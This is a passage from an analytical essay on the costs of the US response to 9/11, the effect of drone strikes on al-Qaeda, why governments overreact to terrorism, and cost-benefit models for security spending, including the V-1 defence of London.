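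Insurers did have to estimate the risk. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies they put the annual chance of losing it at less than one in 30,000. That probably understates the whole risk, because the government had agreed to bear part of the largest losses. But the premium shows that officials could have made an estimate and revised it as the years passed without another large attack.

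### Did the money run out?

US output from 2001 to 2022 totaled roughly $365 trillion. The $5.8 trillion that the government had spent or requested by then was about 1.6% of that. The remaining $2.2 trillion, for veterans, is spread over almost three decades. That comes to about $80 billion a year, or less than 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy.

A single year can be much worse than the average, but even in 2009, when both wars were going on, the response took just under 2% of the year's output by Mueller and Stewart's figures. They put the wars at $150 billion that year and the direct and opportunity costs of domestic security at another $132 billion. To reach the 5% used in the worked example earlier, the response would have had to cost about three times as much and stay at that level for two decades.

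Excluding homeland security spending, the response cost about 1.3% of output a year. That is roughly three times the share that the Soviet Union spent on its war in Afghanistan, and the United States kept it up for more than twice as long. The American economy was still about 50% larger in 2022 than in 2001, after inflation. A banking crisis and a pandemic caused the two deep recessions in between.

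The strongest sign of financial strain is the debt. The Costs of War Project calls the post-9/11 wars "credit card wars" because the government largely borrowed the money instead of raising taxes. Federal debt held by the public rose by about $21 trillion between 2001 and 2022, from about a third of GDP to nearly 100 percent. But even if the government had borrowed all of the $5.8 trillion, that would explain only a little over a quarter of the increase. Tax cuts, the banking crisis and the pandemic account for much of the rest.

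Lenders didn't behave as if the country was going bankrupt, either. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from about 5% in 2001 to below 1% in 2020. Rates have risen since, which makes the war debt more expensive to carry and will make the next emergency a little harder to pay for. The economy might also have grown slightly faster if the money had gone into factories or research. That would be a real loss, but far short of the bankruptcy bin Laden said he wanted.

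### Political will and lost opportunities

The United States lost the political will to fight in Afghanistan while it still had the money. It overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda and fought them for twenty years. In August 2021 it left, and the Taliban retook the country. The United States could have afforded to stay, but President Biden argued that it had other priorities. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?*, a study of al-Qaeda's internal letters, reports that he said China and Russia would like nothing better than to see the United States bogged down in Afghanistan for another decade.

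The withdrawal from Afghanistan was a success for attrition, but mostly for the Taliban, who wanted foreign troops out of that country. Al-Qaeda wanted them out of the whole region, and in mid-2025 the United States still had about 40,000 military personnel in the Middle East. American voters and presidents had apparently decided that staying in Afghanistan was not worth the cost but that keeping bases in the Gulf was, the kind of difference Kydd and Walter's account would predict.

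What the United States lost by spending the money this way is harder to measure. Lindsay Koshgarian, a budget analyst quoted by CBS News, argues that two decades of war and counterterrorism came at the expense of health care, education and action on climate change. Mueller and Stewart more precisely cite a group of experts who estimated that $2 billion spent on vaccinating children and on community nutrition programmes could save more than 1.5 million lives. The $2 billion is less than 3% of what Mueller and Stewart counted as the extra yearly spending on domestic security.

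These comparisons show what the money could have done, but the government might not have spent it that way. It might have cut taxes or bought more aircraft carriers, and the lives in the vaccination example would mostly have been saved in other countries. Still, resources were limited, and those used for the response were unavailable for anything else. Attention was limited too. By the time of the withdrawal, both the Trump and Biden administrations had decided that the country should concentrate on Russia and China. Nobody can say with confidence what American officials would have noticed or done about either country if terrorism had taken up less of their time.

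The response did not exhaust the United States financially. It may have wasted several trillion dollars, but the country could waste that much and stay rich. Americans did lose patience with one war in particular.

### What the response did to al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda also suffered losses. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), an earlier version of their paper, Mueller and Stewart note that the United States and its allies drove the group out of its base in Afghanistan, killed or captured many of its key members and overthrew the government that had protected it. They think bin Laden adopted the plan to bankrupt America only after these losses.

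The survivors regrouped in the tribal areas of north-western Pakistan, where the United States began attacking them with drones in 2004. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* examines what happened next using more than 400 Arabic documents from bin Laden's house. These are better evidence than official claims of success, since al-Qaeda's leaders were writing to each other and had little reason to overstate what the CIA had achieved. They may still have misled one another, and the documents stop in May 2011.

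For several years the strikes achieved less than American officials hoped. Al-Qaeda had clear procedures for replacing people, and in 2008 and 2009 its leaders described their situation in Pakistan as good. The branch that planned attacks on the West was the exception. Its new head in 2008 wrote that he was "not competent", and bin Laden came to agree. When the leaders looked for a replacement in 2009, they found that the strikes had killed the plausible candidates.

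The United States then stepped up the campaign, and in 2010 it began to kill experienced people faster than al-Qaeda could train new ones. Al-Qaeda's leaders stopped holding meetings and restricted travel. One warned bin Laden that his next letter might take two or three months. They could suggest only two people to lead a large attack inside the United States, and bin Laden rejected both. In January 2011 he approved a complete withdrawal from the area.

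Al-Qaeda ran out of skilled people first. A new recruit could carry a rifle within weeks, but a forger, a smuggler or a planner of foreign attacks took years to replace. The group was also short of money by 2010, and its inability to pay its members may explain some of its trouble controlling them. But its leaders could still send orders, arrange a ransom and start a plot against oil tankers. The study concludes that drone strikes took years of sustained pressure to work, and then worked only partly.

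The letters also contain little sign that the strikes were a provocation that helped al-Qaeda. Thousands of Pakistanis protested against the strikes, but al-Qaeda's leaders never reported that local support had grown as the strikes became more frequent. Kydd and Walter would worry most about such growth in support, though the letters reflect only what the leaders could see.

Drone strikes were only a small part of the $8 trillion. Their cost is hard to separate completely from the rest, since they depended on intelligence and on having forces in neighboring Afghanistan. But much of what damaged al-Qaeda's leadership seems to have been fairly cheap compared with occupying countries.

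The Iraq war, by contrast, is the clearest case of the American response helping the wider jihadist movement, and it was also the most avoidable part of the spending. Al-Qaeda had no branch in Iraq before the invasion and announced one in 2004, during the occupation. That branch later became the Islamic State, which broke with al-Qaeda, seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, and drew the United States into another war.

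By 2025 al-Qaeda was a loose network of regional groups with weak central leadership. A US strike had killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul in 2022, and the group had not publicly named a replacement. The last attack in the West with a known link to al-Qaeda was a shooting at a naval air station in Florida in December 2019. But the group again had training camps in Afghanistan, under the Taliban, who had sheltered it before 2001.

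Al-Qaeda's African branches, meanwhile, have grown much larger than the organisation bin Laden commanded. Al-Qaeda had about 400 fighters in September 2001. JNIM, its branch in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, now has perhaps 6,000. Al-Shabaab in Somalia takes in an estimated $100 million to $200 million a year, enough to pay for the September 11 plot at least two hundred times over. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *25th Anniversary of 9/11 Attacks* (2026) cites a United Nations monitoring team's finding that money from these two groups has strengthened the network even though its senior leaders remain marginalised.

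NPR's *The state of al-Qaeda, 25 years after Sept. 11* (2026) reports that analysts disagree about whether all this makes al-Qaeda obsolete or more threatening than ever. They may disagree partly because they mean different groups. The organisation that attacked New York is much weaker, while the groups that now use its name are richer and have more fighters but put most of their effort into local wars. Several governments think the branch in Yemen, which once celebrated two bombs that never went off, is the one that most wants to attack abroad.

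## Why do defenders overreact, and when do they hold back?

American officials kept raising the homeland security budget for years after the FBI had searched the country for al-Qaeda cells and found none. They were probably no more foolish than other officials. Frightened voters pay little attention to how likely an attack is, officials have more to lose from an attack than from wasteful spending, and attacks make people angry as well as afraid. Yet most attacks provoke no such expensive response, and some leaders have held back and kept their jobs.

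### Ignoring the odds

Suppose a family would lose $10,000 if its cellar flooded. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 100, a pump that prevents it is worth about $100 to them. At 1 in 1,000, it is worth about $10. People often don't reason this way about things that frighten them. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that when emotions are strong, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect and thinks terrorists have a working knowledge of it.

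*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments. In one, researchers vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in water and asked people how much they would pay to remove it. The amounts people offered did not vary with the size of the risk, which was ten times as large in some versions as in others. In the other, people asked for about as much money to face a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to face a certain one. Difficulty picturing very small numbers might explain the arsenic result but not the shock result, since people know the difference between 1% and certainty.

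This helps an attacker who can't attack often. If the public demands $1 billion a year of protection whether attacks come every year or once a decade, the attacker can strike once a decade and provoke the same spending at a tenth of the cost.

People don't ignore likelihood altogether, though. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a November 2001 survey in which a representative sample of 973 Americans judged the chances of several events over the next year, including terrorism risks, such as being hurt in an attack, and routine risks, such as violent crime. Only their answers about terrorism depended on whether they lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center. So people had views about where terrorism was likely, but they may still have left those views out when deciding what to demand from the government. Mueller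 and Stewart recount that when Americans asked Gregory Treverton, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, how to protect their families from terrorists, he told them that their risk was essentially zero and that they should do nothing. He found that this answer hardly satisfied anyone.

Some Americans tried to protect themselves by driving instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart cite two estimates of the resulting deaths. The first is 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003, or about 1,000 a year, due to fear of flying and the inconvenience of the new screening. The second is 500 or more a year, counting only people who drove short distances because security had made flying slower and more expensive. They treat these as separate losses, but adding them may count some deaths twice, since both estimates include travellers who drove to avoid the queues.

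Both numbers are hard to estimate. About 43,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so an extra 1,000 is an increase of little more than 2%, which a change in the economy or the weather could produce or hide. But even the lower estimate means 5,000 deaths over a decade, while the hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Not all of these drivers were neglecting probabilities. Someone who drives to avoid a long queue at airport security is making an ordinary choice about time, and the danger comes from the government's response rather than from panic.

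Officials could correct for the public's fears, but Mueller and Stewart found that the Department of Homeland Security made a similar mistake in how it chose which sites to protect. It often gave each site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 points for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. Suppose a remote dam scores 80 and 0, and a city bus station scores 30 and 20. The dam would rank higher, by 80 to 50, even though it has no chance of being attacked. Standard risk assessment multiplies likelihood by loss, which would give the dam a score of zero.

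### What voters can see

Officials who understand the odds may also have good personal reasons to act as if they didn't. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that governments, like people, have an "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, and that this bias is especially strong when they can get credit for responding.

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models how elections affect the kind of security a government buys. In the model, a terrorist group can choose between several kinds of attack. The government can spend money on measures that voters can see and that stop one kind of attack, such as airport scanners, or on hidden measures that work against all of them, such as informants.

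Suppose a group will attempt ten attacks next year, two each on planes, trains, markets, schools and stadiums. The government can spend $1 billion on scanners that make it impossible to attack planes. One of the two would-be hijackers gives up and the other bombs a train, so the scanners prevent one attack. Spending the same money on informants would prevent three. A government that cared only about safety would choose the informants.

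But voters can't see informants. If a minister says the money went on secret intelligence work, they don't know whether it did or whether she gave it to her friends. They can see the scanners, so they reasonably treat them as evidence that the government is trying. A government that wants to be popular at the next election then buys too many scanners, even if everyone is rational.

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the problem gets worse when ministers would rather keep the money for their own purposes, when they care less about terrorism than voters do, and when terrorists have more kinds of attack to choose from. If the group in the example could choose from fifty kinds of target, airport scanners would achieve even less. He proposes that voters make re-election more attractive, for example by demanding less from the government on matters other than security. Ministers would then have more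 to lose from an attack, but few voters would like this trade-off.

The model mainly explains why governments buy the wrong security. A government could overspend on scanners, underspend on informants and still spend too little in total. It is only a model, so it can't show how large the effect is in practice. Aksoy's *Electoral and partisan cycles in counterterrorism* provides some evidence that elections are an important influence on what democratic governments do about domestic terrorism, and that their effect depends on the government's ideology.

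More pressure from voters can even make a country less safe. Dragu and Polborn (2014), in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, show in another model that this can happen when the executive is free to choose any policy. If the law explicitly limits what the executive may do, the same pressure makes the country safer. In practice, voter pressure could reduce safety through provocation, for example, because the harsh measures that voters applaud may also help the attackers recruit.

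### Measures that outlive their purpose

Suppose a checkpoint costs $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents $1 million of damage a year, so the government should close it. But the official who decides keeps none of the $50 million saved by closing it, and she loses nothing by leaving it open. If she closes it and an attack follows, she will have to explain herself to a committee, even if the checkpoint would have missed the attack.

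Experience may not change her mind, because a year without an attack seems to show that the checkpoint works, while an attack seems to show that the country needs more checkpoints. Only a study of costs and benefits could show that the checkpoint should go, and her department has little reason to order one. Mueller and Stewart report that Congress's auditors asked the Department of Homeland Security for such a study of its plan to scan every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that a study would be useful but said it would place significant burdens on its resources. Mueller and Stewart estimate that it would have taken a few skilled analysts a year at most.

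Governments do withdraw some measures eventually. The United States stopped making most airline passengers take off their shoes in July 2025, more than 23 years after a man tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoes. Some measures also last because the danger does, so a measure's age doesn't show that it is wasteful. But an official in this position would keep a useless measure as readily as a useful one.

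Security measures that stay in place contribute to exhaustion because they turn one attack into a yearly expense. If each scare adds $1 billion a year in security spending and no measure is ever removed, ten scares leave the defender paying $10 billion a year, even if the attacker has since stopped.

### Anger and reputation

Attrition is supposed to work by making resistance too expensive. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether an attack can instead make its target more determined. In February 2016 they gave 1,761 Americans, mostly strangers to the subject doing small paid tasks online, a description of the dispute between the United States and China over American military operations in the East China Sea. Each person read one of five versions, chosen at random:

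- Nothing further happened.
- China shot down an American plane and killed the pilot.
- A Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes and hit an American plane, killing the pilot.
- A Chinese plane made the same kind of passes but narrowly missed.
- An American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm.

The researchers then asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims. They had registered their design and analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick out the most striking results afterwards.

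| Share of people willing to | Nothing happened | China shot down a plane |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Run at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Bear some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

One death raised support for force from a minority to a clear majority. These effects were about six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people that China's forces in the area were weaker, rather than stronger, than America's.

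Shooting down a plane might give people a good reason to favor a firmer policy, because it suggests that China is more aggressive than they had thought. Comparing the collision with the near miss was meant to rule out this explanation, since the Chinese pilot flies just as dangerously in both and only luck determines whether anyone dies. Support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision. Willingness to bear economic costs rose from 58% to 66%, while the increases on the other two measures were too small to be statistically convincing. The crash in the storm had no detectable effect on any of the four measures, so a pilot's death alone was not enough to harden people's views.

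Dafoe and colleagues attribute this to reputation and honour. A country that backs down after an attack may look weak and invite more attacks, and its people may feel humiliated. The evidence for honour is somewhat better. The shooting and the collision clearly made people care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but there was only suggestive evidence that they affected concern for America's reputation.

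If a reputation for hitting back prevents attacks, some retaliation that looks excessive is worth its cost. The experiment also used an imaginary incident with another state, and participants who supported force didn't have to pay for it. But real attacks on a few people have moved opinion just as sharply. Dafoe and colleagues point out that American public opinion turned in favour of military action in Iraq after the Islamic State beheaded two American journalists in 2014.

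Attrition may still work. Decades of public opinion research have found that casualties reduce American support for a war, and that the first few reduce it the most. Perhaps an attack creates support for a war and casualties in the war then wear that support away, which is the order of events bin Laden and Naji needed.

Leaders can also make the anger harder to control. In work on China, *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that leaders who denounce foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A president who calls an attack an act of war will find it difficult to respond with only a police investigation.

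### Which states take the bait

All governments have angry citizens and nervous officials, but only some respond to terrorism by punishing whole communities. In *When Do States Take the Bait*, Blankenship (2018) compared countries between 1981 and 2011 and found that those with weak bureaucracies were the most likely to respond to terrorism with repression. Legal and political constraints on the executive had no clear effect.

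His explanation is that weak states know too little about their own people. A government with good records and informants can find the four men who planted a bomb, but one without them knows only which district the men came from, so it arrests everybody there. This suggests that repression results more from poor information than from anger. It also suggests that legal limits may have less effect in practice than Dragu and Polborn's model implies, although Blankenship studied repression and they studied security from terrorism.

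Strong democracies still restrict their citizens after attacks. *Terrorism Civil Liberties and Political Rights* (Hunter, 2016) studied 48 democracies from 1971 to 2007 and found that terrorism weakened both civil liberties and political rights, more in some types of democracy than in others. A rich state can also overreact in ways a poor one can't afford. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, a country it understood badly, although it had an excellent bureaucracy at home.

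Attackers presumably consider how a defender will respond. Carter (2013), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerilla Attacks*, asked whether groups choose targets to provoke a forceful response or to avoid one. In his terms, a terrorist attack targets civilians and a guerrilla attack targets soldiers or police.

He began with a model of when provocation makes sense. Let D be the total damage that the government does when it hits back, and let s be the share of it that falls on the group. The rest falls on civilians, which hurts the government and helps the group. By hitting back, the government gains sD − (1 − s)D, which is positive if s is more than one half. Now suppose the attack itself is worth v to the group after subtracting its costs. Provoking the government is better for the group than doing nothing if

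v + (1 − s)D − sD > 0, which is the same as s < 1/2 + v/(2D).

If v is 2 and D is 10, for example, provocation happens when between 50% and 60% of the damage falls on the group. Within that range, the government would have preferred no attack, but once attacked, it does better by hitting back. Hitting back is therefore not a mistake, even though it is what the enemy wants.

Carter then analysed more than 9,700 attacks by domestic groups in Western European democracies between 1950 and 2004. Governments responded with immediate physical force to nearly 10% of guerrilla attacks but only about 1% of terrorist attacks. When they did use force, on average 53% of the damage fell on the attacking group after guerrilla attacks, compared with 22% after terrorist attacks. Their restraint after terrorist attacks fits the model well, since force would mostly have hurt people outside the group.

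Groups seemed to take this into account. They were more likely to attack soldiers and police when the government's last response had harmed many civilians, but only if they could expect to lose no more than about three members. Beyond that, the chance of a guerrilla attack fell sharply. A statistical model in which groups anticipated the government's response predicted 84% of their choices correctly, compared with 62% for one in which they didn't. The published version, Carter (2015), is a little more cautious and concludes that guerrilla attacks are only "sometimes" associated with provoking force, while terrorist attacks are generally associated with avoiding it.

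The 1% figure is good evidence that European governments usually held back from using force immediately. Carter counted only physical force, not new guards, scanners or laws, so the figure doesn't show that governments spent sensibly. September 11 was also far outside the range of his data. Even within that range, governments were about 350% more likely to use force against a known group when an attack on civilians caused 27 casualties than when it caused one.

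### Leaders who held back

During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, an incident much like the one in the experiment. Military commanders pressed President Kennedy to strike back. Dafoe and colleagues recount that he saw how easily the crisis could escape his control and offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a deal, which Khrushchev accepted.

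An apology makes this kind of restraint easier, because the victim can stand down without looking weak. Apologies helped calm Britain in 1904, after Russian warships fired on its fishing boats at Dogger Bank, and the United States in 1937, after Japanese aircraft sank the gunboat *Panay*. A group that wants a war won't apologise, so governments that face terrorists usually have to hold back without an apology.

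Mueller and Stewart argue that politicians worry too much that restraint will hurt their careers, because voters have often accepted it. After the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Lebanon, for example, Ronald Reagan withdrew the troops and won 49 of the 50 states in the next year's election. When a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 and killed 270 people, the United States and Britain relied on sanctions and years of police work, which led to the conviction of a Libyan intelligence officer. In November 2008, gunmen from a Pakistani militant group killed 166 people in Mumbai. India's government decided not to attack Pakistan and won a general election six months later.

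These cases show that voters can accept restraint, but not how often they do. Voters in 1984 were probably thinking more about the economy than about Lebanon. Reagan also went beyond restraint by abandoning the mission, and bin Laden later cited that withdrawal as evidence of American weakness. After Lockerbie and Mumbai, the governments avoided war without giving the attackers what they wanted, which seems a better model.

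The bombing of the USS *Cole* is a more worrying case of restraint. In October 2000, al-Qaeda killed 17 American sailors on the ship while it was refuelling in Yemen. The United States sent investigators and did not retaliate with force. This looked much like the patient response to Lockerbie at the time, but it looked negligent after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington eleven months later.

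Holding back in 2000 may not have been negligent. The United States had fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's camps in 1998, after the group bombed two American embassies, and the strikes hadn't stopped it. More missiles in 2000 might not have stopped it either, but a leader can't prove that to the families of the dead. Overreacting is easier to defend, because the leader can claim credit for every attack that doesn't happen.

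So Mueller and Stewart could be right about most cases and still fail to persuade politicians. Suppose restraint is safe 19 times out of 20, but the twentieth time a much larger attack follows and ends the leader's career. If overreacting does the leader almost no personal harm, a 5% chance of ruin is reason enough to overreact, even when restraint would be better for the country.

### Prudent responses that turn out to be unnecessary

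Suppose the police think there is a 10% chance that there is a bomb on a railway line, and an explosion would cause $500 million of damage. Closing the line for a day would prevent the damage and cost $20 million. The expected saving is 10% of $500 million, or $50 million, so they should close the line. Nine times out of ten there will be no bomb, and journalists will say the police panicked.

The next morning, the police arrest a hoaxer who admits to making the call. The chance of a bomb falls to 1% and the expected saving from another day's closure falls to $5 million. If the police keep the line closed, they are now overreacting, although the closure itself has not changed. A fair judgment depends on what the police had reason to believe each day and whether they changed their response when the evidence changed. This is why America's early security spending after September 11 is easier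 to defend than its later spending.

The test also requires that the 10% estimate was reasonable, because officials can justify almost anything by believing in a large enough threat. One closure can't show whether they exaggerated, since there is usually no bomb even when a 10% estimate is right, but a long record can. If the police closed the line 100 times on warnings they rated at 10%, they should have found about ten bombs. If they found one, their estimates were probably much too high, unless the closures scared the bombers away.

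This works only if officials write down their estimates as numbers beforehand, because no later event can prove a word like "high" wrong. And for something like a nuclear explosion in a city, even careful officials will never have a record of 100 cases to check.

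## When is it sensible to spend far more than the attacker?

The hoaxer who threatened the railway line paid for a phone call, and the police spent $20 million closing the line. They were still right to close it on the first day, because they expected the closure to prevent $50 million of damage. The hoaxer's spending would have mattered only if the police could have used it to judge how serious he was.

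People often compare the two sides' spending anyway. Lohn notes that some writers take heavier spending by defenders as a sign that attackers have the advantage. The comparison may help to predict which side will run out of something first. But a defender deciding whether to buy protection should compare its cost with the loss it avoids. Let p be the chance of a loss without the protection, q the chance with it, L the size of the loss and C the cost of the protection. It is worth buying if

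(p − q) × L > C.

The attacker's costs don't appear in this rule. L should cover everything the defender would lose, including lives, and C should cover queues and closures as well as wages and equipment.

### A $4 million missile and a $40,000 drone

Suppose a drone that cost $40,000 is flying towards a power station. It has a 50% chance of doing $50 million of damage, counting the blackout. A $4 million interceptor missile would cut that chance to 5%. The cost-exchange ratio is 100 to 1, but firing the missile reduces the expected damage by $22.5 million (45% of $50 million), so the defender comes out $18.5 million ahead. The missile would be worth firing at any price up to $22.5 million, more than 560 times the price of the drone.

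If the drone were heading for a $2 million warehouse instead, the missile would save only $900,000, so the defender should let the drone through. The cost ratio is 100 to 1 in both cases.

The defender should also check whether a cheaper defense would work. Suppose a burst of gunfire costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of damage from 50% to 20%, and a second burst cuts it to 8%. Two bursts save $21 million in expected damage for $100,000. Firing the missile instead would save another $1.5 million but cost another $3.9 million. So the missile is well worth its price, but only to a defender without guns.

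### How much protection to buy

A defender either fires a missile or doesn't, but can buy a little or a lot of most other kinds of security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model of a company deciding how much to spend on protecting something like a customer list. They write t for the chance that someone attacks it, λ for the loss if the attack succeeds, and v for its vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company buys no more security. They combine the first two into L = tλ. If the company spends z on security, an attack succeeds with probability S(z, v), and the company's net benefit is

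[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The first part is the loss avoided and the second is the cost. Each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, so the company should keep spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by one dollar.

The simplest version of the model sets S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how well security spending works. The net benefit is then highest when

avL/(az + 1)² = 1, which gives z = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

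Suppose an attack is certain, v is 0.5, the loss L is $10 million and a is 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 of security halves the chance of a breach to 25%, but the next $100,000 cuts it only to about 17%. Since avL is 50, the best amount to spend is (√50 − 1)/0.00001, or about $607,000.

| Spending on security | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
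| $0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| $100,000 | 25% | $2.50 million | $2.60 million |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $1.25 million | $1.55 million |
| $607,000 | 7.1% | $0.71 million | $1.31 million |
| $1 million | 4.5% | $0.45 million | $1.45 million |
| $2 million | 2.4% | $0.24 million | $2.24 million |

The company should accept a 7% chance of losing $10 million, because reducing it further costs more than it saves.

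The $607,000 is about 12% of the $5 million that the company would expect to lose without more security. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of that expected loss for two broad classes of the function S, including the one used here. For this simple version, the limit is 25%.

In Gordon and Loeb's second class, S = v^(az+1), very vulnerable things are so expensive to protect that the company shouldn't try. With a loss of $400,000 and the same value of a, it should spend nothing when v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Their example is a company's plan to sell one of its divisions, which could leak through so many people that watching them all would cost too much. A government may face a similar problem with crowded streets.

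Whether to spend more therefore depends on how much the next dollar would save. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of an imaginary appliance maker that buys security $1 million at a time. For a database worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach, the first million saves $10 million and the fourth saves exactly $1 million, so the company stops there. A second database of the same value has an 80% chance of a breach but gets only $3 million, because security works so much better on it that little risk remains after that.

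The 37% limit doesn't hold for every kind of security. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that satisfy all Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but make it best to spend up to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical assumption about smoothness, he raised that figure arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples involve protection that removes nearly all the risk at a fixed price. If the shopkeeper expects $1,000 of broken windows and a $900 shutter would prevent them all, he should buy the whole shutter, because half a shutter would save him only half as much. Mathematicians have since extended the 37% limit to a large family of other functions, so it remains a reasonable first guess. A defender who wants to spend nearly the whole expected loss should be able to explain why its protection, like the shutter, would remove nearly all the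 risk at a fixed price.

Companies can also spend too little, because they may ignore what a breach costs other people. If the breach above also cost customers $20 million, the full loss would be $30 million and the best amount to spend on security would rise from $607,000 to about $1.12 million. The company has no financial reason to spend the extra money unless the law or its customers force it to.

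### One attack and 10,000 sites

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites like the one in the example, and every manager believes that an attacker has chosen her site. If each follows the model and spends $607,000, together they spend about $6 billion.

Now suppose the attacker will hit only one site, and nobody knows which. Each site's chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, so its chance of a successful one is 0.00005 and its expected loss is $500. The first dollar spent on security at a site reduces the expected loss there by only half a cent, so the best amount to spend at each site is zero.

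In Gordon and Loeb's terms, spreading the attack over more sites lowers t, the chance that a site is attacked, but doesn't change v, the chance that an attack succeeds. The best amount to spend on a site depends only on its expected loss, which is t times v times the loss from a successful attack. Lowering t therefore has the same effect as lowering v by the same proportion. The best amount is zero when the expected loss is $100,000 or less.

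| Number of sites the attacker might choose | Expected loss at each | Best spending at each | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $607,000 | $607,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $124,000 | $1.24 million |
| 40 | $125,000 | $11,800 | $472,000 |
| 50 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $0 | $0 |

However many sites there are, the best total spending never exceeds $1.25 million, or 25% of the country's expected loss of $5 million. The frightened managers spend almost 5,000 times that limit. Each does the arithmetic correctly but puts a 50% chance into the formula instead of 0.005%, much as Sunstein's account of probability neglect would predict. The attacker only has to leave its target uncertain, which is how Naji hoped to scatter a government's guards.

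A country that spends nothing on individual sites can still pay for protection that works wherever the attack comes, such as Bueno de Mesquita's informants. If spending on informants reduced the risk as effectively as spending at the right site, the country could treat itself as a single target and spend $607,000 on them. That would cut its expected loss from $5 million to about $700,000. A repair to widely used software works in the same way, since its maker can copy it to every site for almost nothing. Most of the savings come from protection that covers many targets at once, though Gordon and Loeb did not model it.

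The answer changes if attacks become common. With 10,000 sites, the expected annual loss at each site reaches $100,000 only if there are 200 attacks a year. Below that number, adding security at every site wastes money, even though 199 attacks would cost the country almost $1 billion. A government would find it hard to tell the public this after 50 attacks. It would do better to show that it was spending the money on catching the attackers.

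### Attackers who switch targets

Gordon and Loeb assume that security doesn't affect whether anyone attacks, but real attackers take it into account. Suppose the attacker inspects all 10,000 sites and chooses one of the least protected. If the government spends $607,000 on each of 5,000 sites, about $3 billion in total, the attacker will choose one of the other 5,000, and the country will still expect to lose $5 million.

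The managers may protect their sites anyway. At first, each has only $500 to gain by diverting the attacker to another site. But as more managers buy protection, the same risk is spread over fewer unprotected sites. When only ten are left, each has a 1 in 10 chance of an attack and an expected loss of $500,000. Their managers would then be right to worry, although the same fear was unreasonable at first and the danger to the country has not changed.

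Heavier spending can also be sensible when attackers can switch targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to include an attacker who makes its own choices. It finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb recommended, because the attacker's choices add to the defender's risk. But that result concerns one defender, and a country with thousands of similar targets also has to consider whether an attacker who avoids a well-protected site will give up or attack another.

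Diverting an attack to another site may greatly reduce the damage. Suppose one of the sites is a chemical plant where a successful attack would cost $1 billion. If $5 million of security persuades the attacker to choose an ordinary site instead, the expected loss falls from $500 million to $5 million. So a government should protect the few places where an attack would be far worse than average, even if the attacker will only move elsewhere. It has to count every kind of loss when it chooses those places. If it counted only damage to its own buildings, it would mistake a shift in attacks from those buildings to civilians for a success.

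### Flying bombs over London

In June 1944, Germany began attacking London with the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft packed with explosives. *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* reports a wartime British study which found that the Allies lost £3.80 for every pound the Germans spent on the weapon.

| Allied cost | For each £1 spent by Germany |
|---|---|
| Damage and lost production | £1.46 |
| Bombing launch sites and other V-1 targets | £1.88 |
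| Fighter aircraft | £0.30 |
| Guns, balloons and other static defences | £0.16 |
| Total | £3.80 |

The £1.46 is mostly direct damage, and the other £2.34 is induced cost. The £3.80 total would fall only to about £3 if the calculation included all of Germany's own costs and the defence of Belgium, which the Germans also attacked.

The Allies could afford to spend more because Britain and the United States together produced about four times as much as Germany in 1944. Even £3.80 took no larger a share of their output than £1 took of Germany's. Germany couldn't afford the V-1 and the larger V-2 rocket, because it had to give up other weapons to build them. It badly needed jet fighters and better anti-aircraft weapons, which would probably have helped it more. In a despatch published by The Gazette in 1948, the commander of Britain's air defences wrote that the Allied armies across the Channel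 "went on unimpeded by the worst the flying bomb could do".

The Allied fighters, guns and balloons were almost certainly worth their cost. They destroyed about 53% of the V-1s that the defenders spotted. If those V-1s would have done as much damage on average as the ones that got through, the Allies avoided about £1.60 of damage for every 46p they spent on these defences. The guns also improved quickly. They destroyed 17% of the V-1s that entered their zone in their first week on the coast, and 74% in the last week of August, when they had better radar and shells that exploded near a target.

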